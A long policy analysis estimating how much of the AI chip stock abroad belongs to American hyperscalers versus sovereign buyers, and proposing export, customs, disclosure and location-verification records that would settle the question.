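The first case is impossible because it leaves only one percentage point in the United States for everyone except the hyperscalers. Epoch AI's estimates for CoreWeave and xAI total about 1.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Tesla disclosed another 120,000 in September 2025. Together, the three companies had about 1.5 million H100e, or 7.6 percentage points, mostly in the United States.

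Let *n* be the number of points that companies other than the hyperscalers own in the United States. The hyperscalers own the other 72 − *n* points there. If they own nothing in mainland China, the rest of their 71 points must be in other countries:

71 − (72 − *n*) = *n* − 1

If *n* is 7.6, hyperscalers own at least 6.6 points abroad, or 37% of foreign deployments. The assumption about China seems safe for Nvidia chips, since Epoch AI isn't aware of American hyperscalers using the weakened versions they would need there.

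CoreWeave's European sites lower this minimum slightly. Its Norwegian building accounts for only a quarter of a point, but if a fifth of all its chips were in Europe, the minimum would fall to 5.8 points, or 32%. The xAI estimate probably makes the minimum too low, because Epoch AI mostly counts xAI's chips only once they are running.

The 71% figure for the hyperscalers' share is a bigger problem, because Epoch AI's newsletter put that share at about two-thirds. Using 67% instead would cut the minimum to 2.6 points, or 14%.

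But 6.6 points is a minimum for hyperscaler chips abroad, because it assumes that CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla are the only other owners of AI chips in the United States. The true figure must be higher, since smaller neoclouds, national laboratories, universities, banks and carmakers also own some there. Each point they own in the United States means another point of hyperscaler chips abroad. Hyperscalers would have half of foreign deployments, or 9 points, if these other owners had 2.4 points in the United States, about 480,000 H100e.

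That figure would not be hard to reach. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave has an interest in looking large, but if the estimate is right and refers to computing power, those 15 have less than 852,000 H100e. If a little over half of that amount were in the United States, it would almost reach the figure by itself.

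Laboratories and ordinary companies add more. Epoch AI estimates that in the first nine months of 2024 AMD shipped about 57,000 H100e of the MI300A, a chip mainly for scientific computing, including at American national laboratories. Nvidia says that carmakers and the finance, manufacturing and health care industries spent $15 billion on its systems in the year to July 2026. At $25,000 per H100e, that would buy 600,000 H100e worldwide, though more than half of that year fell after 2025 and some of the money may have come from Tesla.

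### How much sovereign buyers could own

Nvidia's sovereign sales provide a similar estimate for national buyers. They were 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia chips. Using 62% for Nvidia's share gives

0.15 × 0.62 = 0.093

or about 9 points. If all those chips are outside the United States and China, sovereign buyers own about half of foreign deployments.

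That is probably too high, because it applies one year's sales to a stock that took four years to build. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old by year's end. If sovereign buyers took 15% of Nvidia's sales in 2025 and nothing before, they would have about 6 points, or a third of foreign deployments. If the 15% is right, the true figure is likely between 6 and 9 points.

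The estimate also treats a share of revenue as a share of computing power. Correcting for the hyperscalers' bulk discount would lower the 9 points to about 8.6 or 8.8. Sovereign buyers may also own AMD chips, as Humain does, which would raise their total a little.

Where sovereign customers install their chips could matter much more. Some customers that Nvidia counts as sovereign may install chips in the United States. Each point installed there lowers the sovereign total abroad by one point and, because the American total stays at 72, raises the hyperscaler total abroad by one point.

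Some evidence suggests this has happened. Nine points would be about 1.8 million H100e, and three of the five countries where Nvidia says its sovereign customers are mainly based are European. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined seem to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the latest estimate is only 818,000.

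Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses a somewhat higher figure for European capacity. It assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, which would be about 1 million H100e, including everything that American cloud companies own there. Even if every chip in Europe belonged to a sovereign buyer, 4 of the 9 percentage points would have to be somewhere else. Some of those chips could be in Canada or Southeast Asia, and some may not be installed yet because the buildings for them aren't ready.

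### Changing the American share

The minimum for hyperscalers is a small difference between large numbers, so an error of a few points in the American share changes it a lot. The table holds China constant at 10%, the hyperscalers at 71% and the known American owners at 7.6%.

| US share | Points elsewhere | Hyperscalers own at least | Sovereign share if they own 6 points | Sovereign share if they own 9 points |
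|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 22 | 10.6 points (48%) | 27% | 41% |
| 70% | 20 | 8.6 points (43%) | 30% | 45% |
| 72% | 18 | 6.6 points (37%) | 33% | 50% |
| 74% | 16 | 4.6 points (29%) | 38% | 56% |
| 76% | 14 | 2.6 points (19%) | 43% | 64% |
| 78% | 12 | 0.6 points (5%) | 50% | 75% |

If the American share is higher, sovereign buyers could account for more of the foreign total, because more of the hyperscalers' chips could be at home and a fixed number of sovereign chips would be a larger part of a smaller total. Customs-based estimates would need to be accurate to within about two percentage points for the minimum to stay above 29%, and Epoch AI's estimates of the American share differ by more than that.

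These limits also depend on China's share. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives the United States 75%, China 15%, the European Union less than 5% and everyone else 5%. That leaves 10 points outside the United States and China, of which the hyperscalers must own at least 3.6, or 36%, almost the same percentage as before. But sovereign buyers could then own at most 6.4 points abroad, so the 9-point estimate would have to be wrong or include chips in the United States. MUFG credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, and its American and Chinese shares match those for known clusters in March 2025, so they are probably not a separate measurement.

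### Bringing the dates together

The ownership figure is for the end of 2025, but the 72% probably covers imports up to the middle of 2026. 何's figure for the American share of computing power added in the first half of 2026 is 78%. If the world's stock was growing 2.5-fold a year, the American share of the total would have been about 68.5% at the end of 2025.

That figure raises the hyperscalers' minimum for the end of 2025 to 10.1 points, or about 2 million H100e. Those chips presumably stayed abroad. By mid-2026 they would have been 6.4% of a world total of about 32 million H100e, or 35% of the 18 points then outside the United States and China.

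The world total for mid-2026 is uncertain. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of more than 60 sites, operating or under construction, with about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide. Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e. To reach that total, the world would have had to add more computing power in six months than in all previous years combined, which doesn't fit the growth rate in Epoch AI's sales data. The 12 million may include unfinished capacity.

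The choice hardly affects the result. With 44 million, the hyperscalers' minimum is 6.3 points instead of 6.4, because faster growth in 2026 also implies a lower American share before then. The dates matter more, because if the 72% covered only the period up to the end of 2025, the minimum by mid-2026 would be about 4.2 points out of 16, or 26%.

Hyperscalers own 71% of existing computing power but have a smaller share of the newest sales. Of those 71 percentage points, 37 come from their ownership of about 60% of all Nvidia computing power, and 34 come from other chips such as TPUs and Trainium. Nvidia's "Hyperscale" customers provided 55% to 57% of its data-center revenue in the two quarters to July 2026, though the figure for the first of those quarters was about half before Nvidia reclassified a customer. If hyperscalers bought 50% to 57% of new Nvidia computing power and everything else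 stayed the same, they would have 65% to 69% of all new computing power.

The United States received 78% of the world's new computing power. Hyperscalers could have installed everything they bought in the first half of 2026 there, unless other companies in the country bought at least 9% to 13% of the world total. CoreWeave, xAI and others may well have bought that much, but the figures don't prove that hyperscalers installed any of their new chips abroad.

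Sovereign buyers probably accounted for 14% to 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue by mid-2026, depending on their share a year earlier. That would be 9 to 13 percentage points of the world's new computing power, out of 22 for all countries except the United States. China's own production accounts for little of the 22, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If China received 5 points, including its own production, sovereign buyers would have taken 53% to 76% of the new computing power outside the United States and China.

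Sovereign buyers could therefore have bought most of the chips recently added abroad without yet owning most of the chips installed there. That depends on the chips being abroad, though, and the top of the range is hard to believe given how few large sovereign sites were running.

The balance may have shifted again since then. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. Most of those chips probably went to Google. Any that Anthropic bought and installed in the United States wouldn't change the hyperscalers' foreign minimum, because they would lower the hyperscalers' total and raise *n* by the same amount.

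### Chips in China and chips in storage

The two datasets give different shares for China, which also changes the shares left for everyone else. The customs-based estimate places about 10% of the world's computing power in China, while Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%. The ownership figure leaves out diverted chips, which would explain about 3.3 points of the 5-point gap at Epoch AI's median estimate. The customs-based estimate therefore probably already counts many of these chips in China.

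If the diverted chips haven't already been subtracted from the 18 points elsewhere, removing 3.3 points for them would leave 14.7, and the hyperscalers' 6.6 points would be 45% of the total instead of 37%. If 8 points of chips were diverted, the top of Epoch AI's range, the hyperscalers' share would be about two-thirds. Their 6.6 points wouldn't change, because Epoch AI thinks most diverted chips passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The correction would reduce the amount that sovereign buyers and neoclouds could own.

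All of these figures also include chips that were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. If foreign sites took as long to install chips as American ones, between 2.2 and 2.9 million H100e were running abroad. Counting only running chips changes the split between owners only if some owners had a smaller share of their chips running than others. That may be true of sovereign buyers, since they bought most of their chips recently and often need a new data center, while a hyperscaler can add servers to an existing region.

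### Comparison with other evidence

The hyperscalers' accounts seem to imply a much larger foreign share, because about a quarter of their property is abroad. A quarter of their 71 points is 17.8, nearly all of the 18 points outside the United States and China. CoreWeave, Humain and many others also own AI chips there, so the two figures cannot both be correct.

The conflict largely disappears if most of Google's and Amazon's self-designed chips are in the United States. If all of them are, along with the hyperscalers' few AMD chips, only the 37 points of Nvidia chips could be abroad. To estimate how many are, we average the companies' foreign shares of recent property growth, which range from 8% at Meta to 32% at Microsoft, weighted by each company's purchases from Nvidia. The average is about 25%, which puts 9.2 points abroad, or 51% of foreign deployments.

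This estimate has two errors, which work in opposite directions. Property includes warehouses and unfinished buildings, so the foreign share of Nvidia chips may be below 25%. But some TPUs and Trainium chips must also be abroad, and each tenth of the 34 points of non-Nvidia chips located abroad would add 3.4 points. Reaching the minimum of 6.6 points requires only 18% of the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips to be abroad.

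American companies have a clearer lead in the survey of 775 projects, with 56% to 81% of the value of AI projects outside the United States. If computing power were proportional to dollars, that would be 10 to 15 of the 18 points. But the survey counts American operators of every kind rather than hyperscaler owners, and two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was sold after it ended, so it can't rule out a large rise in sovereign purchases since then.

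| Evidence | Date | American share of foreign deployments | Sovereign or domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide totals alone | End of 2025 | 0–100% (hyperscaler-owned) | 0–100% |
| Totals plus known American owners | End of 2025 | At least 37% (hyperscaler-owned) | At most 63% |
| Nvidia's sovereign revenue | 2025 | At most 50–67% (hyperscaler-owned) | 33–50% |
| Property growth and Nvidia purchases | 2025 to mid-2026 | About 51% (hyperscaler-owned) | At most 49% |
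| Survey of projects, by AI value | To late 2024 | 56–81% (American-run) | 19–44% |
| Oxford census of AI regions | 2025 | 73% (American-run) | Mostly not covered |

The first four rows use the same 18 points, so they don't confirm each other's totals. The American share is higher in the two sources that count operators, as we would expect. Of the figures in the table, Oxford's is the weakest guide to computing power, because it counts regions regardless of their size.

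### The owners in between

Independent neoclouds, Chinese companies abroad, telephone companies, banks and universities account for some of the 18 points, so the shares of hyperscalers and sovereign buyers don't have to add up to 18. The following cases all fit the worldwide totals but differ in how much they assign to "other American sites", meaning sites in the United States that don't belong to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI or Tesla.

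| Assumptions | Hyperscalers | Sovereign buyers | Other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other American sites hold nothing; sovereign buyers own 9 points abroad | 6.6 points (37%) | 9 points (50%) | 2.4 points (13%) |
| Other American sites hold 2 points; sovereign buyers own 6 abroad | 8.6 points (48%) | 6 points (33%) | 3.4 points (19%) |
| Other American sites hold 4 points; sovereign buyers own 5 abroad | 10.6 points (59%) | 5 points (28%) | 2.4 points (13%) |

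The first case is the least plausible because it leaves no chips in the United States for smaller neoclouds, laboratories or ordinary corporations. The third case assumes only 400,000 more H100e at other American sites than the second, so the evidence can't firmly establish whether hyperscalers have a majority or nobody does.

Other owners could realistically account for a few percentage points. Assuming Epoch AI's mix of chip models, the chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites come to about 190,000 H100e, so this one company accounts for nearly one point. Nvidia's sovereign total may also include some of these purchases, because Nvidia lists Singapore as a customer country.

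Chinese companies probably own less AI computing power abroad than their share of foreign cloud regions suggests. They own only about 5% of the world total, and Epoch AI thinks most of their chips are in China. If a tenth were abroad, that would be 0.5% of the world total. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI's ownership data and smuggling estimate both exclude from China's total.

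The classification of regional neoclouds affects the split most, because Nvidia describes them as the main channel for its sovereign sales. In the table's second case, if three-quarters of the 6 sovereign points belonged to private neoclouds with no material public investment, sovereign buyers would have only 1.5 points under CNAS's stricter test, or 8% of foreign deployments. The other owners would have 7.9 points, or 44%. The hyperscalers would still have 48%, and the next-largest group would be private cloud companies rather than governments.

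## The records that would settle the question

The totals A, B, C and D at the bottom of the ownership grid, all for the same date, would show whether hyperscalers or sovereign buyers own most of the AI computing power abroad. Current evidence puts the hyperscalers' share somewhere between about 37% and 67%. Counting by operator, user or country requires a list of deployments. Three entries might look like this.

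| Host country | Owner | Operator | Main user's nationality | Installed H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | American, if OpenAI uses it | 50,800 |
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi government, unless Oracle kept title | Oracle | Emirati | 10,000 |
| France | GENCI | CINES | French | 110 |

A complete list of this kind for every quarter is the smallest dataset that would answer the question by owner, operator and user. It has to be quarterly because the stock of chips grows so fast. At 2.5-fold growth a year, combining one country's March figure with another's figure for the following December would understate the first country's stock by about half.

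The list should name the owners instead of labeling them "sovereign" or "neocloud". Whether a regional neocloud counts as sovereign depends on the definition, and readers who have the names can apply CNAS's or Nvidia's. Some cloud regions have thousands of users, so "mixed" is an acceptable entry when no nationality accounts for more than half of the use. The list can also leave out small sites, since a hundred sites with just under 1,000 H100e each would hold less than 3% of the roughly 3.6 million H100e abroad.

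Nobody has the whole list, but several governments and companies have large parts of it.

### Export licenses

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs American export controls. An exporter that applies for a license must tell the bureau the type and number of chips, the buyer and the end user. The bureau also looks into what happens afterward. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that the bureau uses trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and checks at sites abroad.

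For a country where every buyer needs a license, these files nearly fill a row of the ownership grid. In the Emirates, they would close the largest gap in the public record by showing how many chips American companies could send there under the licenses worth tens of billions of dollars. They contain much less about hosts such as Japan, Ireland and Norway, where buyers generally don't need a license. A license sets only a maximum, so an analyst would also need records of actual shipments.

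The license files may also have a gap of about a year. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department said that companies headquartered in China need a license for advanced chips wherever in the world they operate. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) traces this requirement to November 2023. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the government had left an opening for about a year, and that it is unclear how many chips went through it. Those chips belong in column D, but the license files can't show how many there were if nobody applied for a license.

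American law keeps license applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The Commerce Department made that decision in November 2025, when it announced the limits for G42 and Humain. It could use the same exception to publish totals by country and type of buyer, without collecting new data.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion rule, published in January 2025 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is the closest any government has come to requiring a count of this kind. It built on the program in the bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which let data centers abroad apply for trusted status instead of needing a license for each shipment. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a law firm's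 summary, says the new rule split the program in two. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single authorization to build data centers in many countries, according to another firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

Under that authorization, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. Countries other than the United States and 18 allies and partners could hold at most a quarter of the company's total, with at most 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with 3 million H100e, for example, would have had to keep at least 1.5 million in the United States. It could have put up to 750,000 in all countries outside the group combined, including up to 210,000 in Malaysia.

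To show that it was under the 7% limit in Malaysia, a hyperscaler would have had to count its computing power there and divide it by its worldwide total. The counts from all five hyperscalers would fill cell a₂ of the grid, and their counts for the Emirates would fill a₃. Japan was on the allied list, so a company could have complied without separating its chips there from those in Ireland or Australia, and a₁, the cell for Japan, could have stayed empty.

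The rule would have left gaps in the other columns too. Kelley Drye describes an exception that let each buyer import up to 26.9 million "total processing performance" (TPP) a year. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the exception covered about 1,700 H100s per buyer. A hundred buyers using it in full could have imported 170,000 H100e a year, or nearly 5% of what was abroad at the end of 2025, without applying for a license.

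The Commerce Department never enforced the rule, though the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. The limits were the burdensome part, because they would have changed where companies built. A government that wanted only the data could require the counts without the limits.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that finally removed the AI Diffusion provisions also creates some records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published. It requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Nvidia's reported halt on shipments covered only the four Southeast Asian countries.

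Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file the reports. So when a server maker ships a rack to Microsoft in Johor, the server maker files the report.

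For new shipments, the reports and license applications together could fill all four cells in Malaysia's row. The reports would cover the American hyperscalers and the American neoclouds, and the license applications would cover the Malaysian companies and everyone else. This depends on the reports including the number of chips, the model and the site, and on the bureau adding them up.

The rule also covers transfers within a country, which customs offices don't record. Such transfers could matter very soon. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), describes reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If a Malaysian operator sells its chips to another Malaysian company, it needs a license even though the chips stay in the same building.

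Chips that were already in the five countries on November 19 don't appear in these records unless someone moves or sells them. This gap will shrink as new chips arrive. If computing power there keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips shipped since the rule will provide about 60% of it by November 2027 and 84% a year later. Reaching those shares will take longer if Nvidia's halt lasts.

### Records of Chinese users

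Another part of the November rule applies to data centers in every country and concerns their users instead of their owners. Exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which equals about 760 H100s. With their servers and networking, that many H100s need about 1.1 megawatts. The threshold is low, since CoreWeave's Norwegian building has about 67 times that much computing power.

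Until this rule, the American government had little reason to keep such records. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud.

Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to continue. By then the bureau should have its first substantial set of records on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Those records might include Oracle's capacity for ByteDance. But the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of social media companies, so chips used to recommend videos on TikTok may not count.

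The applications will probably understate the total. An operator can stop serving Chinese customers instead of applying, or divide them among sites to keep each below the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau adds up "linked" data centers, meaning those that share work over a network, and advises companies with several sites to consider whether theirs would count as linked. The records also won't show whether a data center has users of any other nationality, such as American, Danish or Emirati.

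Still, the rule requires data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A cloud company usually has to identify a customer's nationality to confirm that it isn't Chinese. Many companies will therefore soon have most of the information for the "main user's nationality" column, whether or not they report it.

### Asking the chip where it is

Location verification could test whether a chip is still in the country where its owner reported installing it. The CSET researchers compared physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspection and "ping-based" verification met all their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

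In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after one millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometers. The chip can't be in China, but it could be in Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor or the Indonesian island of Batam, each of which falls in a different row of the grid. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* likewise describes the method as ruling out distant locations without revealing an exact one. Using several servers in different places would narrow the area, though network delays make it hard to tell apart places this close together.

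A ping doesn't identify the chip's owner, operator or user. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining pings with a central registry of chips. The registry would be more valuable than the pings for the ownership grid, because it could record an owner for every chip. The pings would then help catch entries that had become false. They would not work at air-gapped sites, which are probably more common among governments than among cloud companies, so column C would need more physical inspections than the other columns.

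IAPS estimates that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or under 30 cents for each of the 3.6 million H100e abroad. The estimate presumably leaves out what data centers would spend on installing and supporting the system. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

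Location checks would help most with diverted chips, where estimates differ widely. Nanos and colleagues say their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. If that figure covers only the computing equipment, it is enough power for about 1 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 1.8 million if all were B200s. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025, a year earlier, was 660,000.

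The Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced chips. As of mid-November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might include in the annual defense bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him "of course we can do this". Foster also said that Nvidia never put this in writing, so there is no public commitment.

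### A customs code for AI servers

Customs offices already record nearly every AI server that crosses a border, but they group AI servers with ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues partly address this by calculating the average value per server. On trade routes to China through Indonesia and Malaysia, they find an average of $350,000 to $450,000, and conclude that many of these servers must be AI servers.

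That method works when the average price is extreme, but it can mislead when imports are mixed. If a country imports 100 AI servers at $400,000 each and 900 ordinary ones at $10,000 each, the average is $49,000. That might suggest rather expensive ordinary servers, although AI hardware makes up 82% of the value.

A separate code for AI servers would remove the guesswork. Governments could define an AI server by the total processing performance (TPP) of its chips, which exporters must already calculate to find out whether they need a license. Declarations under the code should also include the number and model of the chips, because a shipment's value is a poor guide to its computing power.

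International agreement on a six-digit code would take years. The edition of the codes that takes effect in January 2028 is already final, so a shared code would probably have to wait for the next one. Countries can add their own longer codes much sooner. Even if only the United States did this, and its customs service counted the AI chips entering and leaving the country, analysts would have a much better figure for chips outside the United States and China, because that figure is the world total minus the American and Chinese totals.

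Countries other than the United States and China now hold an estimated 12 to 22 percent of world computing power. A precise American count could narrow that range to a few percentage points, and diversion to China would then be the main uncertainty. But even a perfect customs code would give only each country's total, not the split between American cloud companies and sovereign buyers.

### European energy reports

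The European Union has a reporting system that records data centers' owners as well as their countries, though its purpose is to track energy use. Under a 2024 regulation, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of power for computing equipment report every year to a European database. That is enough for about 340 H100s with their servers and networking. The reports include the data center's owner and operator, location, computing power capacity in kilowatts, and electricity and water use.

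The forms that companies complete each year for their data centers in the EU don't include the number of AI chips. A 40-megawatt building could hold 19,000 B200s or none. Adding the number and model of AI chips to the form would provide chip counts for 27 host countries and would take little extra work, since the companies already fill in the rest. Norway and the United Kingdom are outside the EU, so the counts would still leave out some of Europe's larger sites.

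Co-location is a harder problem because the database lists the owner of the data center, but its tenants may own the chips. If the CoreWeave building were in Sweden, it would appear under its landlord's name. The form would need a line for each tenant above some size, and landlords, who don't currently need to know their tenants' chip counts, would have to ask for them.

The public can't look up individual sites in the database because the regulation makes their figures confidential, and the European Commission publishes only totals. Totals by country and type of owner would be enough to answer the ownership question.

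With roughly 5% of the world's AI computing power in Europe, complete European figures would cover over a quarter of foreign deployments at best.

### What Nvidia and the hyperscalers could disclose

Nvidia could cover far more by publishing one table of its sales by type of customer and by the country where the chips will run. It already estimates who its final customers are, though its published accounts group them by headquarters. Nvidia has had another reason to track destinations since January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) capped a company's licensed sales of certain chips to China at 50% of its volume in the United States.

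Such a table would add the most information about sovereign sales. It would show how many of the chips are in the United States and so don't count toward the foreign total. The names of the largest customers in the category would also let analysts separate government-backed projects from ordinary neoclouds. Nvidia has little reason to disclose this, since investors and governments would be less impressed by the sovereign category if it turned out to be mostly commercial cloud companies.

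The table would leave out Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's products. It would also go out of date if a customer moved or resold the chips. These gaps matter most for the hyperscalers, since nearly half of their computing power doesn't come from Nvidia.

The hyperscalers' foreign total depends mainly on three unknown figures: the percentages of their Nvidia computing power, Google's TPU computing power and Amazon's Trainium computing power that are abroad. Each 10-point increase in the Nvidia percentage raises the hyperscalers' share of foreign deployments by about 21 points. Raising both the TPU and Trainium percentages by 10 points would raise that share by about 19 points.

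The companies could report the total directly. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft already divide their property between the United States and the rest of the world in their annual reports. They could report installed AI computing power with the same split, and so could Oracle. Microsoft has shown that such reporting is possible for one country by publishing its count for the Emirates.

One number from each of the five companies would give A. Whether A is more than half of the total abroad also depends on that total, which could be from 2.4 million to 4.4 million H100e for the end of 2025. Hyperscalers would have a majority anywhere in that range if A were more than 2.2 million, and would not have one if A were less than 1.2 million. If A fell between those figures, analysts would also need a better estimate of the total, which the customs code would help provide.

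No accounting rule requires this disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission could require it of companies listed on American stock exchanges, which would also cover CoreWeave and Nebius. It couldn't require the same of G42 or Humain unless they listed there.

### Trade secrets, targets and paperwork

Companies have good reasons not to publish all of this. A competitor that knew how much capacity Amazon had in Japan could estimate how soon Amazon would run short there, and landlords and power companies could use the same information in negotiations. The owner of a small sovereign data center might not want to reveal its size.

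The figures quickly lose commercial value as they age. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, a six-month-old figure is about 63% of the current total and a year-old figure is 40%, so a competitor would learn little about current capacity from a year-old report. A researcher asking who owned most of the chips on December 31, 2025 could still get the full answer a year later. Officials deciding on a new license can't wait a year, but they can use the confidential records.

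Adding companies' figures together also helps, but the total doesn't always hide each company's figure. If only Amazon and Microsoft have AI chips in a country, Amazon can subtract its own figure from the total and learn Microsoft's. Statistical offices avoid this by withholding totals with too few contributors or by combining countries into regions. Neither practice would affect the main question, because A, B, C and D cover every foreign country at once.

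Physical security is a more serious concern after the Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers. A published figure for a single small country could show an attacker which building is worth the most. National totals for large hosts reveal much less, and combining the Gulf states' figures would protect the smaller ones. Keeping the numbers secret offers only limited protection, since Iran's armed forces named Stargate in their video when outsiders had found no AI chips operating there.

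Location verification raises a different security problem, because it adds something to the chip or its software. Hoefer's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that it could create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on trusted American companies. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a ping doesn't require a "kill switch" that could disable chips remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and says the bill explicitly forbids one. But the clause it quotes says only that the act "may not be construed as requiring" such a mechanism, which wouldn't by itself stop a company from adding one.

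Hoefer would rather have the government vet customers, supervise resellers and monitor cloud companies more closely. Those measures might be more useful than pings for the ownership grid, since they would produce records of owners and users.

How much work compliance takes depends mostly on who has to report. A hyperscaler needs an inventory of its servers to run them, so counting them by country should be easy. A company with a few hundred chips might need a lawyer to find out which form applies. A reporting threshold of 1,000 H100e would exempt it and leave very little computing power uncounted. The user column would take the most work to fill in, because a cloud company's direct customer may resell the capacity. It is also the only column not needed to answer the ownership question.

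### Which records to ask for first

The ranking below weighs how much each record would narrow the current estimates against the cost of collecting and publishing it. The costs are judgments, since nobody has published comparable figures for every record.

| Rank | Record | Cells of the ownership grid | Main gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hyperscalers' capacity by country | All of the hyperscaler column, including A | Every other owner | Low |
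| 2 | Nvidia's sales by customer type and country of installation | All four columns, for Nvidia chips | TPUs, Trainium, resales | Low to moderate |
| 3 | American customs code with chip counts | None directly; the sum of A, B, C and D | Owners | Moderate |
| 4 | Totals from Commerce's licenses and reports | All four columns, for new shipments to the five countries; parts of other rows | Hosts that need no license, older chips | Low |
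| 5 | AI chips in the EU's energy reports | All four columns for EU hosts, if tenants report | Hosts outside the EU | Moderate |
| 6 | Location verification | None directly; corrects rows for diverted chips | Owners, unless there is a registry | Disputed |
| 7 | Limits like those of the AI Diffusion rule | Hyperscaler cells for non-allied hosts | Allied hosts, other owners | High |

Hyperscaler disclosure comes first because five companies could use records they already have to replace the important estimate with the widest range with a count. Nvidia's table would cover more cells but only one seller's chips, and Nvidia would have to estimate some locations. The table ranks above the customs code because it is the only item near the top of the list that would measure sovereign ownership.

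Commerce's records would be the easiest to publish, and they rank fourth only because they cover a limited set of countries. For someone interested mainly in Malaysia, they would rank first. Location verification would also rank higher if the number of diverted chips were closer to 1.6 million H100e than to 660,000, because correcting for them would then change the foreign total more than any plausible error in the American count would.
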